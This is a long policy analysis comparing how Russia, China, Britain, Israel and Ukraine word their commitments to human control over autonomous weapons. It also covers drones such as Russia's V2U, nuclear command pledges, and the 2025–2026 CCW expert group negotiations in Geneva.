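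Both phrases exclude many weapons. The Russian text of 2019 uses *boepripasy*, or munitions, where the translation has "ordnance". Analysts usually call a drone that circles in search of a target and then crashes into it a loitering munition, so the definition, read literally, leaves out the class of weapon that now raises the question most often. The second phrase could exclude nearly every other weapon, because somebody always has to switch a weapon on. Russia also added in 2019 that unmanned aerial vehicles are merely "highly automated" and do not belong to the category. The Lapwing, the hypothetical drone from earlier, would fall outside the definition even in automatic mode.

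In February 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body, that the subject was still unresolved, citing "the absence of working models" of lethal autonomous weapons. The Russian Federation (2018) had complained in Geneva that debate was speculative because no such weapons were operating. Both statements were probably true under Russia's definition of these weapons, and would stay true however many drones picked their own targets. They were false under the American definition, because Israel's Harpy had been selecting which radars to attack since the 1990s.

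Russia insists that these weapons should not be defined by their functions alone. This is partly right, since definitions based only on capability cover too many weapons. But Russia's definition plays down target selection, the function that matters most when asking whether a person made the decision.

### The officials and the academic

Two officials in the Russian foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control restated the position in autumn 2026, one before and one after the last preparations for a CCW review conference in November.

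In an interview published on 19 October, Oleg Postnikov, the department's director, said he saw no convincing grounds for restrictions beyond existing law (Interfax's *Олег Постников* (2026)). When the interviewer mentioned American companies' warnings that AI could get out of control, including in the military, Postnikov replied that the risks were real but that effective mechanisms for dealing with them already existed. He said the most important was for states to obey international law in good faith, and stressed that the law's requirements apply to people, not to weapons systems. He also praised the expert group's September report, which he said took full account of Russian priorities and contained the group's first working definition of these weapons. If he is right, Russia has accepted a common definition, which should make it harder to fall back on its own narrower one.

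Konstantin Vorontsov, the deputy director, spoke on 16 November, the day the conference opened. According to RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026), he said Russia did not share the view that the time had come for restrictions or bans beyond existing law. He qualified this with "at the moment" and hoped the group would get a new mandate to keep talking. His reported remarks did not mention human control.

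Vadim Kozyulin, who gave the version that sounds most like an assurance, is a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy, which trains Russian diplomats, and not an official. In Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), he argued that giving some technical functions autonomy does not create an "irresponsible" weapon, because people and state bodies make the decisions about developing, deploying and using it. In April he had told a seminar at the PIR Center (2026), a Moscow research organisation, that AI is merely a tool and that only humans are responsible for killing.

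Kozyulin names three decisions, and selecting the target is not one of them. His statement would be true of a remotely piloted drone whose operator watches a soldier on a screen before deciding to attack. It would also be true of a drone that a crew launches towards a town with an instruction to hit any vehicle it finds, because people developed that drone, deployed it and ordered its use too.

*Военный эксперт Коротченко* (2026), published in September by the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, said that full autonomy blurs the boundaries of legal and individual responsibility for war crimes, which is close to Sparrow's argument. It also reported that Russia, like China, Japan and the United States, is working on systems to manage AI agents that do reconnaissance, choose targets and can also use weapons. It quoted Igor Korotchenko, a military analyst who edits a defence magazine,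 as saying that it was pointless to expect constructive agreements on limiting such weapons while new wars keep breaking out. Neither the statement about responsibility nor Korotchenko's remark is government policy, but they show that Russian state media are willing to print views other than Kozyulin's reassurance.

### Why Russia thinks existing law is enough

Russia agrees with the ICRC that the law of war applies to people, not machines, but concludes that autonomous weapons need no rules of their own. It reasons that this is because an official who sends such a weapon on a mission must already respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and is accountable for failing to.

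That reasoning works for a weapon whose effects the official can foresee, but it is little help with less predictable weapons, because the duty to take precautions doesn't specify how much uncertainty he may accept. Two officers could read the same rule and release the same drone over areas of very different sizes, each believing he had obeyed the law. New rules would be useful mainly for settling cases like this. For example, the ICRC (2026) proposes a ban on targeting people, which would leave less to each officer's reading of the general principles.

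Russia also relies on legal reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and Russia said in 2019 that it checks prototypes throughout development and again when they are in service. A serious review could catch a drone that mistakes buses for troop carriers. But Russia points out that the article does not prescribe how to do a review or oblige a state to share the results. Russia calls this arrangement flexible and effective, though it leaves other governments to rely on Russia's own account of both the review and the result.

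Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can aim more accurately than people and reduce accidental strikes on civilians, partly because they avoid harm caused by an operator's errors and mental or physical state. Arkin makes much the same case, but Russia includes the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the causes of harm.

Counting an operator's attitudes as a source of error gives up part of what others want a human operator to provide. The concern may be that an operator who hates the other side will kill civilians out of contempt, which a machine doesn't feel. But the wording also covers an operator who refuses to fire on a column of refugees. The power to refuse is useful only if operators sometimes use it, and moral objections are among the best reasons to do so.

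Russia's procedural objection is that it is too early to negotiate limits because states have not agreed on a definition of the weapons. It wanted one that would cover future weapons, make sense to scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and not hold back technology. That standard was hard to meet, especially in a group where Russia could block any wording it disliked. Russia has also tried to keep the subject in that group. It voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). In September 2026 the experts agreed on a working definition, which Postnikov welcomed as a significant step. Two months later Vorontsov said that the time for new limits had not come. Russia's position would probably have shifted at least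 a little if the missing definition had been the main obstacle.

The last reason is political. Postnikov attributed the demand for an immediate ban to "radically minded" states that mostly have no serious work of their own in the field. He also accused Western governments of promoting the "responsible" use of military AI to establish rules that suit them. The June paper reasonably asks who decides whether a state has been responsible, and by what criteria. A state that fears being left behind has grounds to distrust criteria its rivals wrote.

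But the demand for binding rules extends well beyond the states that Postnikov described. More than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Being ready to negotiate is more moderate than demanding an immediate ban, so the number does not refute him, but it does suggest that he answered the demand that was easiest to dismiss. The United States shares Russia's view that existing law suffices (Al-Monitor, 2026), and Postnikov stressed that Washington "categorically" rejects any limits on these weapons (Vesti.ru's *В МИД России прокомментировали возможность запрета боевых систем с ИИ* (2026)). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned that if states wait, technology will overtake them.

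Mako's criticism is about how Russia uses its drones. Russian forces control some small drones through a fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam, so the pilot sees the target and can break off until the last moment. This is about as much direct human control as a drone allows. Yet Russian crews have used these drones to hunt civilians deliberately, which people have called a "human safari". According to figures Mako cites, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in 2025, and total casualties from them rose 120 per cent from the year before.

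This damages Russia's position because it undermines the premise that Postnikov called key, that states will apply existing law in good faith. It doesn't prove that autonomy is the problem, since the people who chose those victims could see them. It also doesn't prove that a treaty would help, because a government that ignores the ban on attacking civilians could ignore a new rule too. But some new rules might be easier to check than the old ones. Investigators could look for a prohibited targeting mode in the software of a captured drone, whereas proving that a strike was disproportionate requires knowing what the commander expected.

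### The V2U

Such a search has already begun with the V2U, a Russian attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the drone's components in June 2025, when Russian forces were flying it on the Sumy front. It contains a Chinese minicomputer and a Jetson Orin, a compact module from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software in flight. It also has a laser rangefinder and a downward-facing laser sensor that may help it follow the terrain, according to *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025).

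The intelligence agency says the drone can search for and select targets by itself. The agency has examined the wreckage, which gives its claim some credibility, but it belongs to a country at war with Russia and has an interest in how foreign governments see Russian weapons. Calibre Defence says the components could support what the agency describes if the Russians trained the software well, but it expects the truth to be highly nuanced.

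Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports, however, that the V2U carries a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Where there is phone coverage, the modem could let a person follow the flight and perhaps choose the target. The drone also seems to compare its camera picture with stored photographs of the ground, so it probably uses at least some of its computing power for navigation.

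Long War Journal relays reports that Russia has sent V2Us out in groups of two to about six. The drone's use in combat is therefore well supported, as is the presence of a computer that could recognise targets. The evidence that a V2U has attacked something no person had chosen is much weaker. A flight log could show whether this has happened, as could the software that takes the drone from recognising a vehicle to diving at it, but a list of parts could not.

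### Other Russian weapons

In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators reported that a Russian drone had chosen its own target and killed three people. They said the wreckage held another Jetson Orin and unencrypted recognition code that they could still read (Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). The code is better evidence than a circuit board because it can show what the drone was looking for. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, though, it may not show whether someone had locked the drone onto those people before it attacked. To establish that, investigators would need to know what the code did after it recognised something and whether an operator was connected at the time. The claim is plausible and specific, but it comes from one side, so a second examination by a neutral party would be valuable.

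The Geran, a long-range attack drone, is easier to classify than the V2U. According to a Ukrainian defence adviser cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026), it can now compare what its camera sees with stored map imagery, so Ukrainian jamming of satellite signals does less to throw it off course. This is a navigation aid, and if planners entered the target before launch, the drone only has to find its way there. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s. News reports often call both this kind of navigation and the V2U's abilities "AI", which makes the Geran sound more like the V2U than this evidence supports.

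Russian engineers have worked on guidance and automatic vehicle recognition as well as navigation. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that in 2023 Alexei Florov, a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros, told the defence ministry about talks with a software team on a guidance system for small piloted drones. It also traces patents on automatic recognition of military vehicles to a group of inventors that includes a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. The patents and talks show what people hoped to build, and that the ministry had heard about it, but not what the army then fielded.

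The same investigation distinguishes two abilities that Russian weapons may have. It reports that Russia already uses the first, which is to lock onto a target and keep homing in on it after the operator loses contact. It relies on Ukrainian intelligence for evidence of the second, which is to search for targets and choose among them.

Writers easily confuse these abilities, as they do with the Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia has used heavily in Ukraine. Mako lists it among the AI-assisted drones that frequently hit homes, vehicles, hospitals and schools, but doesn't describe what its software does. A Lancet would be semi-autonomous if it kept its camera on a gun the operator had picked, but not if it flew over a wood and picked the gun itself. The damage could look the same in either case. Mako also writes that final decisions to engage remain with the human commander, which conflicts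 with the Ukrainian account of the V2U. He isn't defending Russia, but he offers no operational evidence for this claim, so it can't outweigh recovered code.

### Which promises could turn out to be false

If Ukraine is right about the V2U, a Russian officer could order one to search a stretch of road, and ten minutes after losing its signal the drone could find and destroy a lorry that nobody has seen.

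The Russian promise most open to challenge is the one from 2025 that an operator or upper-level system must be able to change what a weapon is doing or deactivate it. Russia applied it to all weapons with AI, so it cannot avoid the promise by arguing that a weapon falls outside its narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. If nothing could reach the drone once it had lost its signal, the army broke that promise. The drone's selection of the lorry would not itself have broken it, because the promise allows a V2U to select every target as long as an officer has a working abort button.

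The claim that no working models exist would be false in the ordinary sense of the words. Russia could still defend it by saying that the V2U is a munition, that it is a drone, and that an operator was involved because he launched it. Russia's claim that highly automated systems achieve "adequate" accuracy would also be hard to refute with one strike, even if the lorry was carrying vegetables, because Russia has not said how many mistakes would make the accuracy inadequate.

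Most of the other statements would still be true. People would still have developed the V2U, deployed it and ordered its use, as Kozyulin says. The law would still apply to people, as Postnikov says. Russia could describe the drone as under human control because engineers had tested it, or because its mission had a time limit. An official would still be responsible for having assigned the mission. These statements mainly offer the fourth kind of assurance described at the start, a promise that somebody will answer for the result, which can be kept even if the weapon chooses the target.

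Russia says that responsibility rests with the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use. The Russian state could break that promise by not holding anyone to account. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone whose code they read, an official assigned its mission and ordered its use before it killed three people, and Russia should be able to name that official.

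## China, Britain, Israel and Ukraine: how other governments word the commitment

China and Britain, much like Russia, promise human control but keep the right to decide what that means, though they word the promise differently. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with similar drones, is wary of wording that its army could not follow in combat. Israel's best-known assurance is more specific because it concerns individual targets, but it covers the work of intelligence analysts and not autonomous weapons.

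### China: five tests that a weapon must fail together

In a November 2025 white paper published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese government wrote that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The last phrase suggests that the control is meant to stop weapons from acting without authorisation. If a commander gives a drone too broad a target profile and it destroys a bus, the drone has done nothing unauthorised. The wording therefore protects the chain of command more clearly than it protects the people on the bus. It also does not specify who exercises the control or at what point in an attack.

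The detail is in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which Chinese diplomats submitted to the Geneva expert group. They proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control during the entire task
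- no way of stopping it once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so it would not cover even an ordinary buried landmine. A landmine kills, operates without anyone's involvement once planted, can't be called off, and can't distinguish a soldier from a child. But it doesn't learn, so it has only four of the five.

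A drone would escape the ban even more easily. It could hunt people over a town for twelve hours, with no way for anyone to recall it, and still not count as unacceptable if it attacked only those who seemed to be carrying rifles. Even if it often mistook shovels for rifles, it would not be killing regardless of target. Any weapon with a working stop signal falls outside the ban on that ground alone. A weapon that did have all five characteristics would endanger the army that released it about as much as the enemy, so China would give up almost nothing by renouncing it. In the paper, the list is "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth would make the ban even narrower.

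Weapons in the acceptable category are "always under human control", people can suspend them "at any time", and they comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. Read literally, that excludes a drone that has lost its radio link and many missiles that nobody can recall after launch. The American directive is less strict. Under the literal reading, a drone that reliably tells tanks from buses but that nobody can stop belongs to neither category, because it has too few of the bad characteristics to be banned and can't be suspended.

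Gerald Mako, who also analysed Russia's position, reads China as accepting any weapon that lacks at least one of the five characteristics, provided people have some "appropriate" involvement (*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, Lieber Institute, 2026). In practice, that is close to having a human on the loop. Chinese negotiators would probably use China's paper this way, but its text would equally support another government that demanded a working stop signal on every autonomous weapon China fields.

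The paper proposes rules for a future treaty and would let each country decide its own measures for acceptable weapons. It does not bind the Chinese army. In the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), China says it supports a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. A few days later, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging the Geneva group to finish its work, and China abstained.

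The group agreed on a characterisation in September 2026. China welcomed the result and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting that month. China did not say that conditions had matured. At the group's last session, it had tried to limit the characterisation to weapons designed to kill people. That limit would exclude a drone built to destroy vehicles, even if the drivers were killed.

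### Britain: involvement that depends on the context

In *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that can identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it by setting the limits within which it operates.

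Like Russia's standard, the second option could cover both the commander who watched one road for three nights and one who released the same weapon over a whole district for twelve hours. The phrase would rule out the district-wide attack only if somebody in the ministry or the chain of command decided that the context required more human involvement. "Involvement" is also a weaker word than "control", since a person can be involved in something she has no power to stop.

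In 2023 an MP asked James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, whether he agreed that weapons should always be subject to direct human control and never operate autonomously. Forces News reported that Cartlidge answered with the phrase about context-appropriate involvement, without agreeing to either point. He added that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". That intention could change, and the assurance depends on what "fully" means. British military doctrine in 2017 used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which would have excluded the Harpy and every other weapon then in service. The 2022 policy is better on this point because it applies to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, whether or not it can understand intent.

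In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the government's recognition that weapons without such involvement would be unacceptable, but criticised the lack of detail. A few months later, a member of the House of Lords asked in a written question whether the ministry planned to elaborate on the phrase, so that officers would have guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable.

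The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its position most fully in *JSP 936 Part 1*, its 2024 rulebook for AI. Joint service publications are internal rules, and Part 1 of each contains the directions that staff must follow. This one bases British policy on "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use, but adds that people exercise this control through context-appropriate involvement, so what the stricter term requires still depends on the looser one.

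The rulebook has no list of forbidden weapons because, the ministry argues, almost any concept can turn out well or badly depending on choices made at any point in a system's life. The ministry accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that staff could do so by following the rules.

This is a fair argument against banning a technology, but a list could name targets and places instead. The ICRC's proposal to forbid autonomous attacks on people works this way, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how well engineers will do their work. The British ministry could adopt such a rule now and keep its warships' anti-missile guns.

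British staff have duties that an auditor could check. The 2022 policy set out five ethical principles, and the rulebook turned them into more detailed directives, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). One principle requires clearly defined means for people to control a system throughout its life. Another requires the relevant people to understand the system and its outputs. A developer must therefore be able to show who controls a weapon and how, which is more than China publicly asks of anyone. But the developer may have complied even if the documents show only that a commander enters an area and a time limit.

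The ministry has paid for research on what the phrase should mean at each stage, including *Context Appropriate Human Involvement* (2024), which carries a notice that it does not represent present or future policy. British diplomats have moved closer to the American wording. At the Geneva session that opened on 31 August 2026, Britain favoured the phrase "control and human judgment" and argued that "it is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript. This is right in law, because a machine can't be put on trial, but it may be false as a description of an attack. If a drone in automatic mode picks one truck out of six, neither the drone nor any person has exercised judgement about that truck.

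### Israel: analysts who examine each target

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its main assurance in April 2024, in a written reply to the *Guardian* about software the army was using in Gaza. The IDF said information systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Under its directives, analysts must conduct independent examinations and verify that each identified target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions the army has set. Its procedures also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target.

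No other government discussed here has been this specific about individual targets. The statement assigns the work to people in a particular job, describes what they must verify, and makes commanders responsible for judging proportionality. Most people who demand a human in the loop would be satisfied if those people and their commanders did all of this properly.

The meaning of "independent" matters because the public statement doesn't specify what evidence an analyst must see or how long she should take. An examination could mean going back to the intercepted calls and photographs to work out for herself whether a man belongs to an armed group, or looking at the software's result to confirm that its entries are complete. Some Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that the checks could be very brief.

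The IDF also denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, and described the software in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The distinction matters because an analyst makes the identification herself if the software only gathers files, but if it produces names, she can at most catch its mistakes, and will tend to start by assuming the name is right.

The duty comes from military directives, so Israeli analysts must follow it as an order. Outsiders know of it mainly from the army's own summary, and the army can change the duty without telling them.

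It also covers only targets chosen before a strike, when an analyst can check each building or person that software proposes. She can't check the radar that a Harpy will find for itself two hours after launch. For weapons like that, Israel has relied on a more general argument. Its diplomats told the Geneva talks in the 2010s that people would apply their judgement throughout a weapon's research, programming, testing and approval, up to the decision to employ it. That resembles the Russian position, in which the last human decision is to send the weapon.

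### Ukraine: control as a means to an end

Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want weapons that can finish an attack alone, because Russian jamming cuts so many of its drones off from their pilots. It has not ruled out such weapons in its public statements.

Yaroslav Honchar, a lieutenant colonel who co-founded the Ukrainian drone organisation Aerorozvidka, said in an Associated Press report of January 2023 that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons. He added that Ukraine had not crossed that line "yet" and that he didn't know what would happen in the future. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told the same reporters that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In July 2024 he told the *New York Times* that Ukraine needed "maximum automation". Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026.

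Ukraine's delegation was more careful in Geneva that August. It strongly agreed that responsibility for obeying the law of war cannot pass to machines. But it described judgement and control as "not absolute", since they are meant to serve compliance with the law and the protection of civilians. It said any wording had to take account of realistic battlefield conditions and would be effective only if states were ready to accept it.

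If human control matters only because it protects civilians, a government can reasonably require less of it where a weapon protects them without it. One example might be a drone that attacks only armoured vehicles on a front line that civilians left two years ago. The ICRC's version of the legal argument for human judgement could also allow this if a commander had good reason to expect only lawful targets. The danger is that the army that wants the weapon also decides whether the civilians have left.

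These remarks show a change in what officials are willing to promise. Honchar described a temporary prohibition, while the 2026 statement contains neither a prohibition nor a promise that a person makes the final decision to attack. The speakers had different jobs, so the remarks don't prove that Ukraine has changed its orders.

### Six commitments compared

| State | Words used | Part of an attack they cover | Must a person approve each attack? | Status |
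|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The weapon's design, so that commanders and operators can judge | No | Defence department policy |
| Russia | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Assigning the mission and, in most papers, being able to intervene | No | Diplomatic statements; unpublished military guidelines |
| China | Weapons "under human control" | Unspecified in general; "acceptable" weapons can be suspended at any time | No | Statement and treaty proposal |
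| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Setting limits beforehand or supervising during the attack | No | Defence ministry policy |
| Israel | Analysts conduct independent examinations | Identifying targets before a strike | Each target on a list needs a check, but the wording does not cover targets that a weapon finds itself | Military directives, known from a public statement |
| Ukraine | Responsibility cannot pass to machines; control is "not absolute" | Not specified | Not stated | Diplomatic statement |

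In these statements, none of the six governments promises that a person will approve every attack by every weapon. All six are bound by the law of war, but the statements themselves are not law. The American and British standards are the easiest to hold a government to, because they come with published duties for identifiable officials. Israel's standard calls for the most human work on each target, but outsiders can't read the directives behind it.

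### A firmer promise about nuclear weapons

Some of the same governments have worded their commitments on nuclear weapons much more plainly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it that year in a commitment to maintain human control, as The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) recounts. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a presidential decision.

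China took longer to make the commitment. American officials hoped for a joint statement when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023, but the two governments did not set up formal talks on the subject, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The Diplomat suggests that the earlier American pledges were part of the problem, because China would have looked as if it had been talked into terms Washington had already set. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment in May 2024.

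On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* attributes the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks that Brookings itself convened.

Interpretations of this promise differ. Brookings takes it to mean that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saying that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. On his reading, people must also carry out the order, whereas the leaders' words cover only the decision.

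Russia joined neither the Western commitment nor the Lima statement. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. But Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s often called the Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. A human would still launch the missiles, but without the presidential decision that the doctrine requires.

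Governments can more easily make a precise commitment about nuclear weapons than about other weapons, for several reasons. Everyone agrees on what nuclear weapons are, so a government can't avoid the commitment by calling a warhead a munition or a highly automated vehicle. The commitment covers a single decision, which in most nuclear states only one or a few known people are entitled to make. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so reserving the decision for a president doesn't create a backlog of targets awaiting approval, whereas no president could have studied every target in the American strikes on Iran.

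The nuclear promise also needs few exceptions, whereas a rule that a person must approve every conventional attack would have to exempt ships' anti-missile guns. And governments have less to gain from breaking it, because a state that let software start a nuclear war would mostly increase its own risk of destruction. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* argues that automation can give an army a decisive advantage in conventional fighting, which makes agreement on other autonomous weapons far harder.

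Speed still creates some pressure to automate. If missiles are on their way, a president may have only minutes before they destroy the means of retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) proposes as its first principle that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. Those humans include far more people than the one who gives the order, such as the officers who decide whether a radar signal is a missile and whether the warning is reliable enough to wake the president.

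Suppose the president receives a software-generated warning, rated as highly certain, that forty missiles will land in nine minutes. She has no time to find out whether the missiles exist, but the Lima promise is still kept because she alone decides whether to launch. The American pledge of 2022 is stronger here because it also covers the actions that inform her decision, so a person would have to examine the warning before it reached her.

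## The text on human judgement and control negotiated in Geneva

For conventional weapons, the closest equivalent to the Lima promise is a longer and less clear report that 128 states accepted in Geneva in September 2026. It includes a statement that autonomous weapons need control and human judgement if their use is to comply with the law. The United States and Russia accepted that statement only after other delegations had given up much of the text around it.

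### How the expert group works

The CCW dates from 1980. It is a framework with five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Rules on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it.

The expert group drafts texts for the parties to consider but cannot make law. It met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. The United Nations (2025) recorded its task as formulating "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted a ban and states that wanted no new rules could work on the same text without settling that disagreement.

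The group does not vote. The chair can adopt a text only if no state objects, so any one of the 128 parties can block a sentence or the whole report. An objecting state has the most leverage in the last few hours, when the other states must give up a phrase or lose three years of work. A state's acceptance may mean only that it preferred this report to none.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, the group's first substantial agreement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under one principle, people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for "human-machine interaction" to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully, but lets it take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Neither principle requires anyone to exercise judgement over a particular attack,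 so a government could claim to meet both with careful programming and a signed launch order.

### What the December 2025 draft would have required

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional because no part of it counted as agreed until the whole text was agreed.

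The draft covers any combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is still covered if a person sets its target profile beforehand, so the definition includes the Harpy and the hypothetical Lapwing drone, which has an automatic mode. It also includes weapons used only to destroy equipment.

The main sentence on the human role states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft then lists measures that states "should" take to provide it:

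- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as regards the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. This includes due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
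- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of this requires a person to approve each target. The commander who watched the valley road would easily have met the standard. She would have had more trouble if she had released the same weapon over a whole district, because she could hardly have anticipated what it would hit. But the draft sets no maximum area or duration, so she could have argued that her limits suited the context.

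The draft's measure on deactivation has a gap because it joins the ability to deactivate a weapon and a self-destruct mechanism with "and/or". A drone that nobody could deactivate would still qualify if it self-destructed after six hours.

Read literally, the measure on military objects would keep autonomous weapons from attacking people as such, since a soldier isn't an object. But it is worded only as a "should", and the drafters may not have intended this reading. Before the final session, the ICRC asked states to add an explicit ban on targeting humans, which suggests it didn't think the text contained one.

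The draft covers competence most thoroughly of the five conditions for an informed decision set out earlier. It says states should test weapons in realistic conditions, train the people who use them, provide controls that operators can understand, and try to reduce automation bias. It does not set a minimum time for considering an attack or cover decision-support software, which has probably shaped more strikes so far than autonomous weapons have.

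### The last week

On 3 September, with a day and a half of the meeting left, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript. Switzerland called it the minimum and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. The American delegate thought the overall approach was sound but said the draft's description of the law still needed work. Russia also wanted more changes.

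The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats then made numerous changes over about 15 hours, partly in a closed session without cameras or civil society observers. It cited three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up, according to Xinhua's summary of the Post's report. On the evening of 4 September, in den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that let the group adopt its report in the early hours of 5 September and still date it the 4th.

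Before that night, In den Bosch himself had already removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

The table compares the December draft with the outcome, using Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted report, a summary of it by in den Bosch, and delegates' statements on the final day.

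| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention | Still defined by capability, with a distinction between a class of targets and a specific group |
| Human role | Human judgement and control needed to comply with the law | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
| Which law | International law, in particular IHL | Narrowed to the law of armed conflict |
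| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Added during 2026, then removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
| Changes to the mission by the weapon itself | None that are significant without human intervention | Still covered on the final day |
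| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | Kept, and worded as "must" on the final day |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept |

The definition held up well in the negotiations. Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. This excludes the narrower reading that China had sought. It also makes it harder for an army to keep the Lapwing outside the definition by promising to leave it in manual mode.

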